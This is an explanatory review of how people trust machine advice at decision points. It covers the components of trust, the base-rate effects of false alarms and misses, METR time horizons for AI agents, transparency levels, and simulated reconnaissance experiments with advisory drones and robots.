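# Components of trust in human-machine decisions and how to model them in simulation

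## What trust means at a decision point

Psychologists and engineers who study trust in automation ask why people follow or ignore a machine's advice, and when either is a mistake. Their work belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. The subject took shape in the 1980s, as computer-based decision aids spread and early studies found users accepting plainly wrong advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces early work on matching trust to a machine's abilities to a model that Bonnie Muir published in 1987. It finds that interest grew steeply after 2012, as researchers began to study AI systems too.

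Trust matters most at a decision point, which is a moment when a person must accept, check or reject a machine's proposal, or delegate the decision to the machine, and the choice has consequences. A thermostat that runs a boiler overnight creates no decision point for the people asleep upstairs. The three short cases that follow each include a decision point.

A soldier stands outside a building that a drone has just scanned. The machine advises him to go in without waiting for the armoured robot that could shield him. Doing so would save some seconds, but he may be shot if the advice is bad.

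An air-defence operator sees an aircraft labelled "hostile" on the screen. The operator may not have enough time to check the label, and either accepting a wrong label or rejecting a correct one can kill people. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) recounts how US Patriot missiles have shot down friendly aircraft by mistake. After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado, people returned to part of the decision loop, but the system still shot down another friendly aircraft.

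In the third case, a developer has set a software agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to tidy a company's database. The agent requests approval to permanently delete a table that it lists as unused. The developer could spend ten minutes searching the code for references to the table, but this is the fortieth request of the afternoon.

Checking is easy for the developer and nearly impossible for the operator, and the soldier can check only by opening the door. All three must act on some belief about the machine, and the first step is to specify which belief.

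### Trust as an attitude, and its neighbours

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See place this attitude in a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

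Writing about organisations in 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had placed trust one step later in the chain, defining it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not the first party could monitor or control the second. Theirs was the most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote, and it is still used. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (Alarcon and Capiola, 2025) lists trust among the attitudes but then defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable, citing both Mayer, Davis and Schoorman and Lee and See for the definition.

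The two definitions lead to different conclusions when the danger changes. Suppose the soldier believes the same things about the machine at two buildings, but the second is much more likely to hold a gunman. He will probably be less willing to expose himself there. If so, his trust is lower at the second building under the 1995 definition but unchanged under the 2004 one. This is a strong reason to treat trust as an attitude in a simulation that deliberately varies the threat, since otherwise changing the threat would change trust by definition. The drawback is that researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they have to ask about it with a slider or a questionnaire.

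Reliance is the observable act of following the machine or delegating to it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Some researchers divide the behaviour further. Alarcon and Capiola define compliance as acting when the machine gives a cue, and reliance in the narrow sense as holding back when it gives none. Reliance in the wider sense covers both.

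People's trust in a system can change with little change in how they act on its advice. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The information made the users' confidence in the system's reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Someone who observed only the users' actions would have missed the improvement and concluded that the information was useless.

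Trustworthiness consists of the machine's properties that would justify trust, whether or not anyone perceives them. Alarcon and Capiola add a useful distinction between the cues a machine gives and the user's impression of those cues. In the building search, the drone's true detection rate is a property, the number on the display is a cue, and the soldier's sense that "this thing is usually right" is a perception. Trust can go wrong if the cue misstates the property or the soldier misreads an accurate cue.

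"Confidence" causes more trouble, because people use it for several things. Some writers reserve it for a discrete judgement about a particular event and give trust a wider scope, as Balis and O'Neill note. Others draw a moral distinction, in which only trust involves the other party's integrity. "Confidence" can also mean the operator's self-confidence, which competes with trust in the machine, or the score that a machine attaches to its own output. That score is a cue and may be badly wrong. Balis and O'Neill cite press reports that a US Air Force targeting system had an apparent success rate of 90% but an actual rate nearer 25%.

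Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness in the situation at hand. Overtrust is trust above what the machine warrants, and undertrust is trust below it. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They illustrate undertrust with operators in some paper mills, who undermined the potential gains from automatic controllers by rejecting them.

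Two more of their terms describe how calibration fails. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. A soldier with high functional specificity might trust the drone's heat sensor and doubt its camera, and one with high temporal specificity would trust the camera less once dust begins to blow. A soldier can trust the drone the right amount on average and still trust it too much or too little at most of the buildings.

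None of this vocabulary is settled. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust" in the literature they reviewed, and they single out its confusion with appropriate reliance. That confusion matters at a decision point, where a soldier may follow sound advice only because he is in a hurry. He has then relied on the machine appropriately, but his choice does not show whether his trust was well founded.

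### Three beliefs beneath the attitude

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman based trust in another person on three beliefs about that person. Ability is skill at the task, integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable, and benevolence is the alignment of the person's motives with the truster's own. Lee and Moray had already proposed a parallel set for machines in 1992, and Lee and See later mapped the two sets onto each other. In the machine set, performance is what the automation does and how well. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

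The Trust in Automation (TiA) questionnaire, published in 2019, turned these ideas into 19 items for users to rate. Three of its six scales cover the same ideas in more everyday words: reliability, understanding and intent. An exploratory factor analysis gave the questionnaire's overall structure some preliminary support.

| Where the list comes from | First component | Second component | Third component |
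|---|---|---|---|
| Trust within organisations, 1995 | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Trust in automation, 2004 | Performance | Process | Purpose |
| TiA questionnaire, 2019 | Reliability/Competence | Understandability/Predictability | Intention of Developers |
| Plain terms | Reliability | Understanding | Intent |

Reliability is how often and how consistently the machine performs the task correctly. Understanding is the person's ability to predict the machine's behaviour and grasp the reasons for it. Intent concerns whether the machine's objective and its makers' purpose match what the person wants.

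The TiA questionnaire also has a scale for trust, separate from those for the beliefs. This fits the chain above, in which the components are reasons for trusting and the attitude is distinct from them. The remaining scales cover familiarity and propensity to trust, which is a person's general readiness to trust machines when they encounter a new one.

The table's columns correspond less closely than they appear to. Integrity means keeping to decent principles, which is different from being easy to understand. Similarly, a machine can run a suitable algorithm that no user could follow. Predictability is also classified inconsistently. Lee and See include it in performance in their definitions but put it under process when they sort Jennings's older list, and the 2019 questionnaire groups it with understandability.

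They sorted the items in fourteen earlier accounts of trust into performance, process and purpose. The accounts agreed least on process, which concerns understanding how the trusted party works. Five leave it out and consider only ability and intentions, while performance and purpose are each missing from one. Process is in the scheme in large part because machines whose workings are hidden pose a special problem.

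Some scholars object that trust in the proper sense requires the trusted party to have a motive. Present AI systems have none, they argue, so the word is misplaced. Balis and O'Neill reply that trusting a machine requires only positive expectations of its behaviour, with no assumption about its motives. The intent component of trust can be kept under this definition. A recommender program that gives great weight to speed has an objective because its designers wrote one into it, and the designers had purposes of their own. The soldier can ask whether the program's objective or its designers' purposes match his own without assuming that the program has motives.

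Madsen and Gregor (2000) proposed a rival list of five constructs: perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, and personal attachment. Their list splits performance in two and adds liking for a system, which the three-part scheme leaves out. But it omits whose goals the machine serves, which would matter in the building search, where the soldier and the machine may weigh time differently. The three-part scheme is also still in use. Alarcon and Capiola kept performance, process and purpose for their 2025 model of trust in AI.

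### Where command decisions need trust

The three components describe what a person believes about a machine, but not where in a large organisation those beliefs matter. Balis and O’Neill studied that question for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Drawing on the literature and interviews with experts and users, they identified five "trust points" in AI-assisted military command.

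- Deployment trust concerns the decision to use AI for this purpose at all, which society, the organisation and the individual must each accept.
- Data trust concerns the inputs, including whatever false data an adversary has managed to slip in.
- Process trust concerns how the system handles the data, and also the human work around it.
- Output trust concerns the result that reaches the commander.
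- Ecosystem trust concerns the wider organisation: its headquarters, its training and its distribution of authority.

Their example of process trust is the French Army's use of machines, without AI, to pack parachutes. When the army introduced them, the parachute regiments lost confidence. The army won it back by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed. The soldiers learned nothing new about how the machine worked, but they trusted it because its supervisor had a personal stake in its work.

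Balis and O'Neill describe the five points as multiplicative, so that zero trust at any one of them means zero trust overall. The idea that one point can veto the rest is persuasive, since a commander who thinks the enemy has poisoned the data has little use for even a good algorithm. But multiplying also means that trust of 0.8 at each point gives only 0.33 overall, and their paper contains no measurements that could show whether real commanders' trust behaves that way. The five points are better used as a list of places to examine trust than as a formula for calculating it.

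The soldier at the door can inspect little of the chain behind the drone's output. Other people decided to deploy the drone, trained the software and set the rules for overriding it. He sees the output and has seconds to respond.

### The reconnaissance task and its cost rule

The soldier and the drone come from a series of experiments at the University of Michigan. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a participant has 25 minutes to search 40 sites, one after another, in a simulated 3D town. Of the 40 sites, 23 contain threats. A drone scans each site first. The screen then shows the threat level the drone reports, the average search time with and without the armoured robot, and a recommendation to use the robot or not. The participant presses a key to choose whether to use it.

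Deploying the robot takes about 15 seconds and protects the soldier completely. If he meets a threat without it, he loses 5 points of health. After each site, the mission clock pauses while the participant sees what was inside and uses a slider to report their trust in the recommendations.

In this task, the threat level is the probability of harm at a given site. Severity is how bad the harm would be, which is always 5 points here. The base rate is how often a threat is present before the machine reports anything, which is 23 out of 40, or 0.575. The task is simpler than a decision point as defined, because the participant can accept or reject the advice but cannot check it or hand over the remaining sites.

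When should the soldier use the robot? Let *p* be the probability of a threat inside, *C* the cost of protection, and *L* the loss from meeting a threat without it. With the robot he pays *C* whatever is inside. Without it he pays *L* if there is a threat and nothing if there is none, so his expected loss is *p* × *L*. Protection is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / *L*.

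Bhat and colleagues define each party's reward at a site as the negative of a weighted sum of health lost and time lost. The soldier should therefore use protection when the probability of a threat exceeds the weighted time lost by using protection divided by the weighted health lost by meeting a threat without it.

Calculating the cut-off requires cost and loss to be in the same unit. The experimenters did not set an exchange rate between health and time. They told participants to limit damage to the soldier and to finish quickly, and before each mission asked them to mark on a slider how they weighed the two goals. If a point of health is worth 10 seconds, for example, five points are worth 50 seconds, and the cut-off is 15/50 = 0.30. A soldier with those values should call up the robot whenever he thinks the chance of a threat is above 30%.

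The cut-off depends heavily on the assumption. At 20 seconds a point, it drops to 0.15. At 5 seconds a point, it rises to 0.60, just above the base rate, so a soldier who knew only the base rate would do better to go in unprotected every time. At 3 seconds a point, it reaches 1, so protection is never worthwhile.

The same figures set an upper limit on the value of the drone's advice. With no information beyond the base rate, the soldier who values a point at 10 seconds should use the robot at all 40 sites, which takes 600 seconds. If he never used it, he would lose 115 points to the 23 threats, the equivalent of 1,150 seconds. With perfect foreknowledge, he would use it only at the 23 sites with threats, which takes 345 seconds. A flawless drone could therefore save him at most 255 seconds over the mission, and an imperfect one would save less.

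The rule simplifies the decision by assuming that people value a gamble at its average outcome, which a frightened or badly wounded person may not do. It also evaluates sites separately, even though each second is worth more with three minutes left than with twenty.

The soldier's goals, as distinct from his beliefs, affect the cut-off in this rule. In the simulation that preceded their experiment, Bhat and colleagues set the loss and the cost of protection both at 10 units and let each party weigh health against time, with the two weights adding to 1. If *w* is the weight on health, the cut-off becomes (1 − *w*) / *w*. For a soldier with a weight of 0.7, that is about 0.43. For a machine with a weight of 0.5, it is 1, so the machine never has reason to recommend protection. Even if that machine assessed the threat in every building perfectly, it could still give this soldier advice that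 he is right to refuse.

In practice, *p* is the soldier's own estimate after he has seen the drone's report. How far the report should move that estimate depends on how accurate he believes the drone is. The reliance threshold is the lowest believed accuracy at which following the advice is the better choice. A trust breakdown is a decision point, or several in a row, at which trust leads the person to a worse choice than calibrated trust would have.

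Suppose the display shows a threat level of 0.40, the machine recommends going in without the robot, and the soldier's cut-off for doing so is 0.30. By his own rule he should refuse. But the recommendation might rest on a faulty reading (a question of reliability), on a greater weight for speed than he would give it (intent), or on a good reason that the display does not show (understanding). His key press will be the same whichever of these made him doubt the machine.

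## Trust in the machine's reliability

A soldier who refuses the drone's advice because he suspects a faulty reading doubts its reliability. Reliability involves several similar-sounding properties, and a machine can have some without the others. Competence is what a machine can do at its best, so a drone that can detect a person behind a brick wall is competent at it even if it fails on most passes. Consistency is giving the same answer to the same input. A drone that reports every cellar as empty is consistent, but it is wrong whenever someone is inside. Robustness is maintaining performance when conditions change, such as when dust begins to blow. Any reliability figure is an average over the tested cases, so it reflects robustness only if those cases included conditions like the ones the soldier now faces.

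In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis, Sycara and Walker use "reliability" for automation that makes errors at some rate, usually a constant one, and "faults" for single, typically more drastic events, such as a failed controller that makes a whole system behave erratically. For example, if the camera comes loose on a drone that normally misses one gunman in ten, the drone has a fault, and the old error rate no longer describes it.

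The soldier's trust depends on perceived reliability, which he estimates from what he has watched the drone do and what others have told him. This estimate can differ greatly from the drone's actual reliability. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which a system kept producing faults. Trust reached its lowest point after six trials, then gradually recovered while the faults continued. Knowing about a fault in advance does not necessarily reduce trust, perhaps because people are less uncertain about when the system will fail.

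Performance is the best-supported source of trust across the research. Lewis and colleagues rank reliability and faults as the most important correlates of whether people use automation. A 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots by Peter Hancock and colleagues also found that the robot's own characteristics, including its performance, contributed most to trust, while the environment contributed moderately. The relationships were modest, with an average correlation of 0.26 across all factors. Performance may rank first partly because most experiments have varied the machine rather than the user or the setting. Many experiments also related the machine's reliability directly to use without measuring trust.

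### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A detector can miss a threat or raise a false alarm at a safe site. Suppose the drone catches 90% of threats and raises false alarms at 10% of safe sites. Its overall accuracy is then 90%, whatever the mix of safe and dangerous sites, because it is right about 90% of each kind.

The soldier needs a different number: the chance that there is a threat, given that the alarm has sounded. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the share of threats the drone catches, and *f* the share of safe sites at which it raises a false alarm. Then

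P(threat | alarm) = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

If a machine raises an alarm at 90% of dangerous sites and 10% of safe ones, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common dangerous sites are. If 500 of 1,000 sites are dangerous, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 50 are dangerous, it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 32% are correct.

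| Share of sites with a threat | Chance of a threat after an alarm | Chance of a threat after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 57.5% (the Michigan task) | 92% | 13% |
| 80% | 97% | 31% |

The drone is equally accurate in every row, but its alarms are much less likely to be correct in the quiet district, and its silence is much less likely to be correct in the dangerous one. Ranking machines by accuracy can even put the worse one first. In the quiet district, a useless machine that never sounded an alarm would be right at 95% of the sites, more often than the drone.

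Whether someone should act on an alarm depends on their cut-off for acting as well as on how likely the alarm is to be right. The earlier soldier's cut-off for using the armoured robot is 30%. In the quiet district, an alarm is right only 32% of the time, but he should still obey it because 32% is above his cut-off. If the base rate falls below about 4.5%, he should go in unprotected even after an alarm. If it rises above about 79%, he should use the robot even without an alarm. The drone's report changes what he should do only when the base rate is between those limits.

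Designers can trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the detector's threshold. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, note that designers have generally set alerts to sound easily, which produces many more false alarms than misses. Where threats are also rare, most alarms people hear will be false.

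### Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies responses to warnings, introduced the distinction between compliance with an alarm and reliance, in the narrow sense, on its silence. For a perfectly rational user, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make alarms less believable, and misses should reduce only reliance, because they make silence less believable.

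Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the effects of false alarms and missed failures with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key whenever its value left a safe range. The gauge showed a failure on half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 48 of the 80 trials (60%). One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

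Misses had the effect that Meyer's account predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect one (0.41). They also watched the gauge closely enough that they went along with the alarm's silence on only 5% of the failures it missed. False alarms slowed the response to a true alarm to 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.91 for students with no aid on the same kind of trial. Students whose alarm gave false alarms apparently checked the gauge before they acted, but they still accepted 35% of the false alarms.

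While the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, the students using it steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm, a sign that part of their attention had gone to the gauge. This was surprising because the aid's silence was always right, so they could safely have ignored the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole aid as error-prone, without distinguishing the kinds of error. They also offer the simpler explanation that frequent alarms are distracting in themselves. The experiment cannot rule that out, because this aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials. That also left the students only eight silent trials from which to learn that silence was safe.

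Eye movements give more direct evidence. Wickens and colleagues had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch for ten system failures, again with no alarm, a perfect alarm, one prone to false alarms, or one prone to misses. When an alarm sounded during a busy period, pilots with the perfect or miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges within about four seconds. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 16 seconds, little better than the 19 seconds that pilots with no alarm took to notice a failure. In quiet periods, pilots spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges with the perfect alarm, 11.3% with the false-alarm-prone alarm, 13% with no alarm and 18.6% with the miss-prone alarm.

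When the pilots were busy, both imperfect alarms made them worse at catching failures. Unaided pilots caught 92% of the failures, those with the miss-prone alarm 58%, and those with the false-alarm-prone alarm 42%. These percentages are rough, because each group had only about ten pilots and there were only a handful of alarm errors. Wickens and colleagues cite an estimate from their earlier work that automation stops being useful below roughly 70% reliability. That is a fair warning about poor aids, but no single minimum accuracy applies in every setting. When the base rate is low enough, even a 90% accurate detector gives a soldier nothing to act on.

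A soldier who moves from a dangerous district to a quiet one will hear mostly false alarms, and he is right to believe each alarm less. If he reacts as the students did, he will also begin to doubt the drone's silence, even though silence there is right more than 99% of the time. A simulation that records a single trust rating after each site would combine his justified doubt about alarms with his unjustified doubt about silence.

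### Why reliability is hard to state for AI agents

Testers can describe a detector fairly well with two error rates. The software agent that asked the developer for permission to delete a table is harder to describe, because an agent's success rate falls as its tasks grow longer. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, it has a 67% chance of completing 40 steps without a mistake.

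METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses this decline as a time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of many software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon in the same way. The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

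The two horizons differ widely for a single model. For Claude Mythos Preview, which the company Anthropic built, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives a 50% horizon of up to sixteen hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at four. METR's curve has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*k*),

where *t* is the task length, *H* the 50% horizon, and *k* the steepness of the fall. Horizons of sixteen and four hours give *k* = 1. On that curve, the model would reach 90% success only on tasks of about an hour and three quarters, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A developer about to approve a permanent deletion cares much more about the last figure than the first.

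The ten-minute figure is only a rough estimate. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve's shape is also uncertain for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Marcus objects that a 50% bar does not address reliable performance at all. That is a sound objection to using the headline number as a measure of trustworthiness, though METR also reports the 80% horizon and finds that the two have grown at similar rates.

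METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The update also covered work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful.

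These measurements show the trend in time horizons more reliably than the horizon of any one model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters mostly need the trend, but the developer needs the horizon for this model on this kind of task.

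Records of real work suggest that success also depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded in October on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. By type of task, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with the four hours on METR's tasks.

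The comparison is loose because the models differ and METR's human times come from contractors new to each project, who work more slowly than people who know it. But METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Witkin also points out in *Against the METR graph* that a single mistake rarely causes failure on METR's tasks. An agent that can try again after an error may score well on such tasks, but it can't retry after deleting the wrong database table.

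A 50% success rate can also hide consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help with the mixed tasks but not with those it always fails. Users who could tell these groups apart would know when to accept the agent's work and when to do the task themselves, while to others the results would seem close to random.

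### A good record in a new situation

The same problem is most dangerous when failures are rare. Suppose the drone has scanned 300 buildings without an error. If its true failure rate were 1%, a run that long would occur only about one time in twenty, so a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. But that estimate may not apply to the next building if it has metal-lined walls, which none of the 300 had.

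The 1% limit assumes that the new building comes from the same population as the old ones. Suppose one building in 300 has metal walls and the drone always fails there. A run of 300 buildings would include no metal-walled ones 37% of the time, so a drone with this defect could easily have a perfect record. The record is even weaker evidence if the drone's errors depend on the district, because 300 buildings in ten districts then amount to ten independent tests. Ten successes in a row give a 95% upper limit of about 26% on the chance that the drone fails in an eleventh district.

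If the 300 buildings in the drone's record varied in their walls, weather and lighting, it is reasonable to expect the drone to cope with some further variation, and a soldier who rejected its advice at every unfamiliar detail would lose most of its benefit. But where he has good reason to think that the sensor cannot detect what is inside, he should ignore the reading and use the base rate of danger instead. In the Michigan task that rate is 57.5%, well above his cut-off of 30%, so he should take the 15 seconds to send in the robot. In a district where 5% of buildings are dangerous, he should go in without the robot.

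People often fail to make this adjustment, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did. Lee and See also cite an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. More experience of success would not have helped either crew, because success had taught them to stop checking. A person can notice that a case falls outside the record only if they know what the machine's performance depends on. The soldier, for example, has to know that the drone senses heat and that metal blocks heat.

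## Trust based on understanding

Understanding a machine involves both predicting what it will do and knowing why it does it, and people can have either ability without the other. After watching the drone at a hundred buildings, a soldier may correctly expect it to report every cellar as empty without knowing why. An engineer may know exactly how the heat sensor works but be unable to predict what the drone will report at the next door. Knowing the reasons, whether physical (the sensor detects heat) or psychological (the drone "wants" to finish quickly), matters most when conditions change.

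Transparency is what a machine discloses about itself. Explanation is one form of disclosure, which gives the reasons for a particular output. Familiarity is how much experience a person has with the machine or others like it. None of these guarantees understanding. A drone that sent the soldier every raw sensor reading would be highly transparent, but he could not interpret them in the few seconds he has. Many people drive the same car for twenty years without learning how its brakes work.

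Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, offer a way to write understanding down. They assume that a person has several possible models of the machine in mind and gives each a probability. The person's belief that the machine will do the job to the required standard is then

P(success) = Σ P(success | *M*) × P(*M*),

where the sum runs over the possible models *M*. Suppose the soldier thinks there is a 70% chance that the drone has radar, which works through metal, and a 30% chance that it senses only heat. Either kind of drone is right at 90% of ordinary buildings. Behind metal walls the radar drone is still right 90% of the time, but the heat-sensing one does no better than a coin toss. He should therefore expect 90% accuracy at an ordinary building and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% at a metal-walled one. If he learns that the drone senses only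 heat, the second figure drops to 50% and the first does not move. An explanation should change his trust only where the models he had in mind predict different performance.

Zahedi and colleagues instead use "process" to mean how closely the machine's plan matches the one the person would have chosen. A soldier may understand why the drone scans the roof first and still think it is a bad method.

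### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, gives designers the most prominent model of what a machine should disclose. The model builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which divides a person's awareness of a changing situation into perceiving its elements, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues list the information a machine should supply for each part. They define transparency as a quality of the interface, so a display can be transparent even if its user has understood nothing.

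If the drone has scanned a shuttered bakery and recommends going in without the armoured robot, its message could include any of the three levels.

| Level | What the machine discloses | Message on the soldier's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Its current state, its goals and the action it proposes | "Scan complete. Go in without the robot. Goal: search all 40 sites in time." |
| 2. Reasoning | Its reasons, and the constraints it took into account | "No heat source found. Shutters block the camera. Time weighs more than health in this advice." |
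| 3. Projected outcomes | What it expects to happen, how likely that is, and how uncertain the estimate is | "Chance of a threat: 40%, plus or minus 20 points. Going in without the robot saves 15 seconds and risks 5 points of health." |

With only the first level, the soldier must judge the advice by the drone's general reputation. The third level is enough for him to decide for himself. The drone's estimate of 40% is above his cut-off, so he should refuse the advice, even if he doesn't know how the drone made the estimate. From the second level, he can see that the drone recommended something he would not choose because it gives more weight to time than he does, so he can expect the same disagreement at other buildings.

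The 20-point margin does not affect his choice here, because his expected loss depends only on the average estimate, which he cannot improve. If he could order a second scan, the margin would be a reason to think it might be worth the time.

In Endsley's theory, each stage builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separable, and suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. Disclosing more also gives the operator more to read.

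Designers often overlook that making a machine more transparent may not raise trust in it. If a display reveals that the machine is unreliable, people should trust it less. The design succeeds when operators accept the machine's correct suggestions and override its wrong ones, so higher trust ratings are the wrong measure of success. Some experimenters do, however, deliberately vary transparency to raise or lower trust.

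### The scouting-robot experiments

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested explanations in a task much like the soldier's. Participants recruited online searched a simulated town in three missions of eight buildings each. A robot first scanned each building with a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then chose whether to put on protective gear. Putting the gear on took about 30 seconds, as did taking it off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart its search of the town.

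The robot chose its advice with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for acting on uncertain information. It estimated the probability of danger from its sensor readings, predicted how each declaration would likely affect its teammate's health and the time taken, and picked the declaration with the best weighted result. The software produced explanations by inserting parts of this calculation into sentence templates.

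The experimenters tested two robots of different ability, each with three kinds of message. One robot was always right. The other's faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen, so it declared some dangerous buildings safe, and about one in six of its recommendations was wrong. Some participants received only the robot's verdict. Others also received either its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or the reading from each of its three sensors. In Chen's terms, the confidence figure belongs to the third level and the sensor readings to the second.

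After each mission, participants rated their trust in the robot's ability and their own understanding of its decisions on scales from 1 to 7. The computer logged how often they followed the advice and how often they chose correctly, which meant wearing the gear in dangerous buildings and leaving it off in safe ones. The analysis covered 140 people.

| Average result | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
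|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot: trust in its ability | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Faulty robot: self-rated understanding | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Faulty robot: advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Faulty robot: correct choices | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Faulty robot: successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Perfect robot: trust in its ability | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Perfect robot: correct choices | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

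Both kinds of explanation greatly improved people's decisions with the faulty robot. The rise in how often people followed its advice was not statistically significant, so the explanations mainly changed which advice they followed. Explanations made no significant difference with the perfect robot, which made no errors for people to detect.

The averages allow a rough estimate of how selective people became. Following right advice raises both the "advice followed" and "correct choices" scores, while following wrong advice raises only the first and rejecting it raises only the second. The gap between the scores therefore equals the share of advice that was wrong, multiplied by the difference between the fractions of wrong advice that people followed and rejected. With one recommendation in six wrong, people who saw only the verdict followed about 57% of the wrong advice and 78% of the right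 advice. Those who also saw the confidence figure followed about 28% of the wrong advice and 96% of the right. A person who always obeyed the faulty robot would have been correct about 83% of the time, more often than the first group but less often than the second.

The trust ratings are harder to interpret. With a confidence figure, people rated the faulty robot's ability at 6.15 and the perfect robot's at 6.18. Their decisions were well calibrated, but overall they trusted a robot that made serious mistakes almost as much as one that made none. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more when it gave its confidence because the information made it more useful. Such a robot is arguably a better adviser, but if the ratings reflect its usefulness, they are a poor guide to what people thought of the camera.

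*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports another version of the message, which gave readings from the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone. The averages for the shared conditions are identical, so this is not an independent replication. With the faulty robot, trust was 4.28 and correct choices were 74.0%, almost the same as with no explanation. A broken camera reports no gunmen whether or not any are there, so people could suspect the camera and still not know whether to wear the gear. The microphone resolved the doubt when it picked up an unfriendly conversation.

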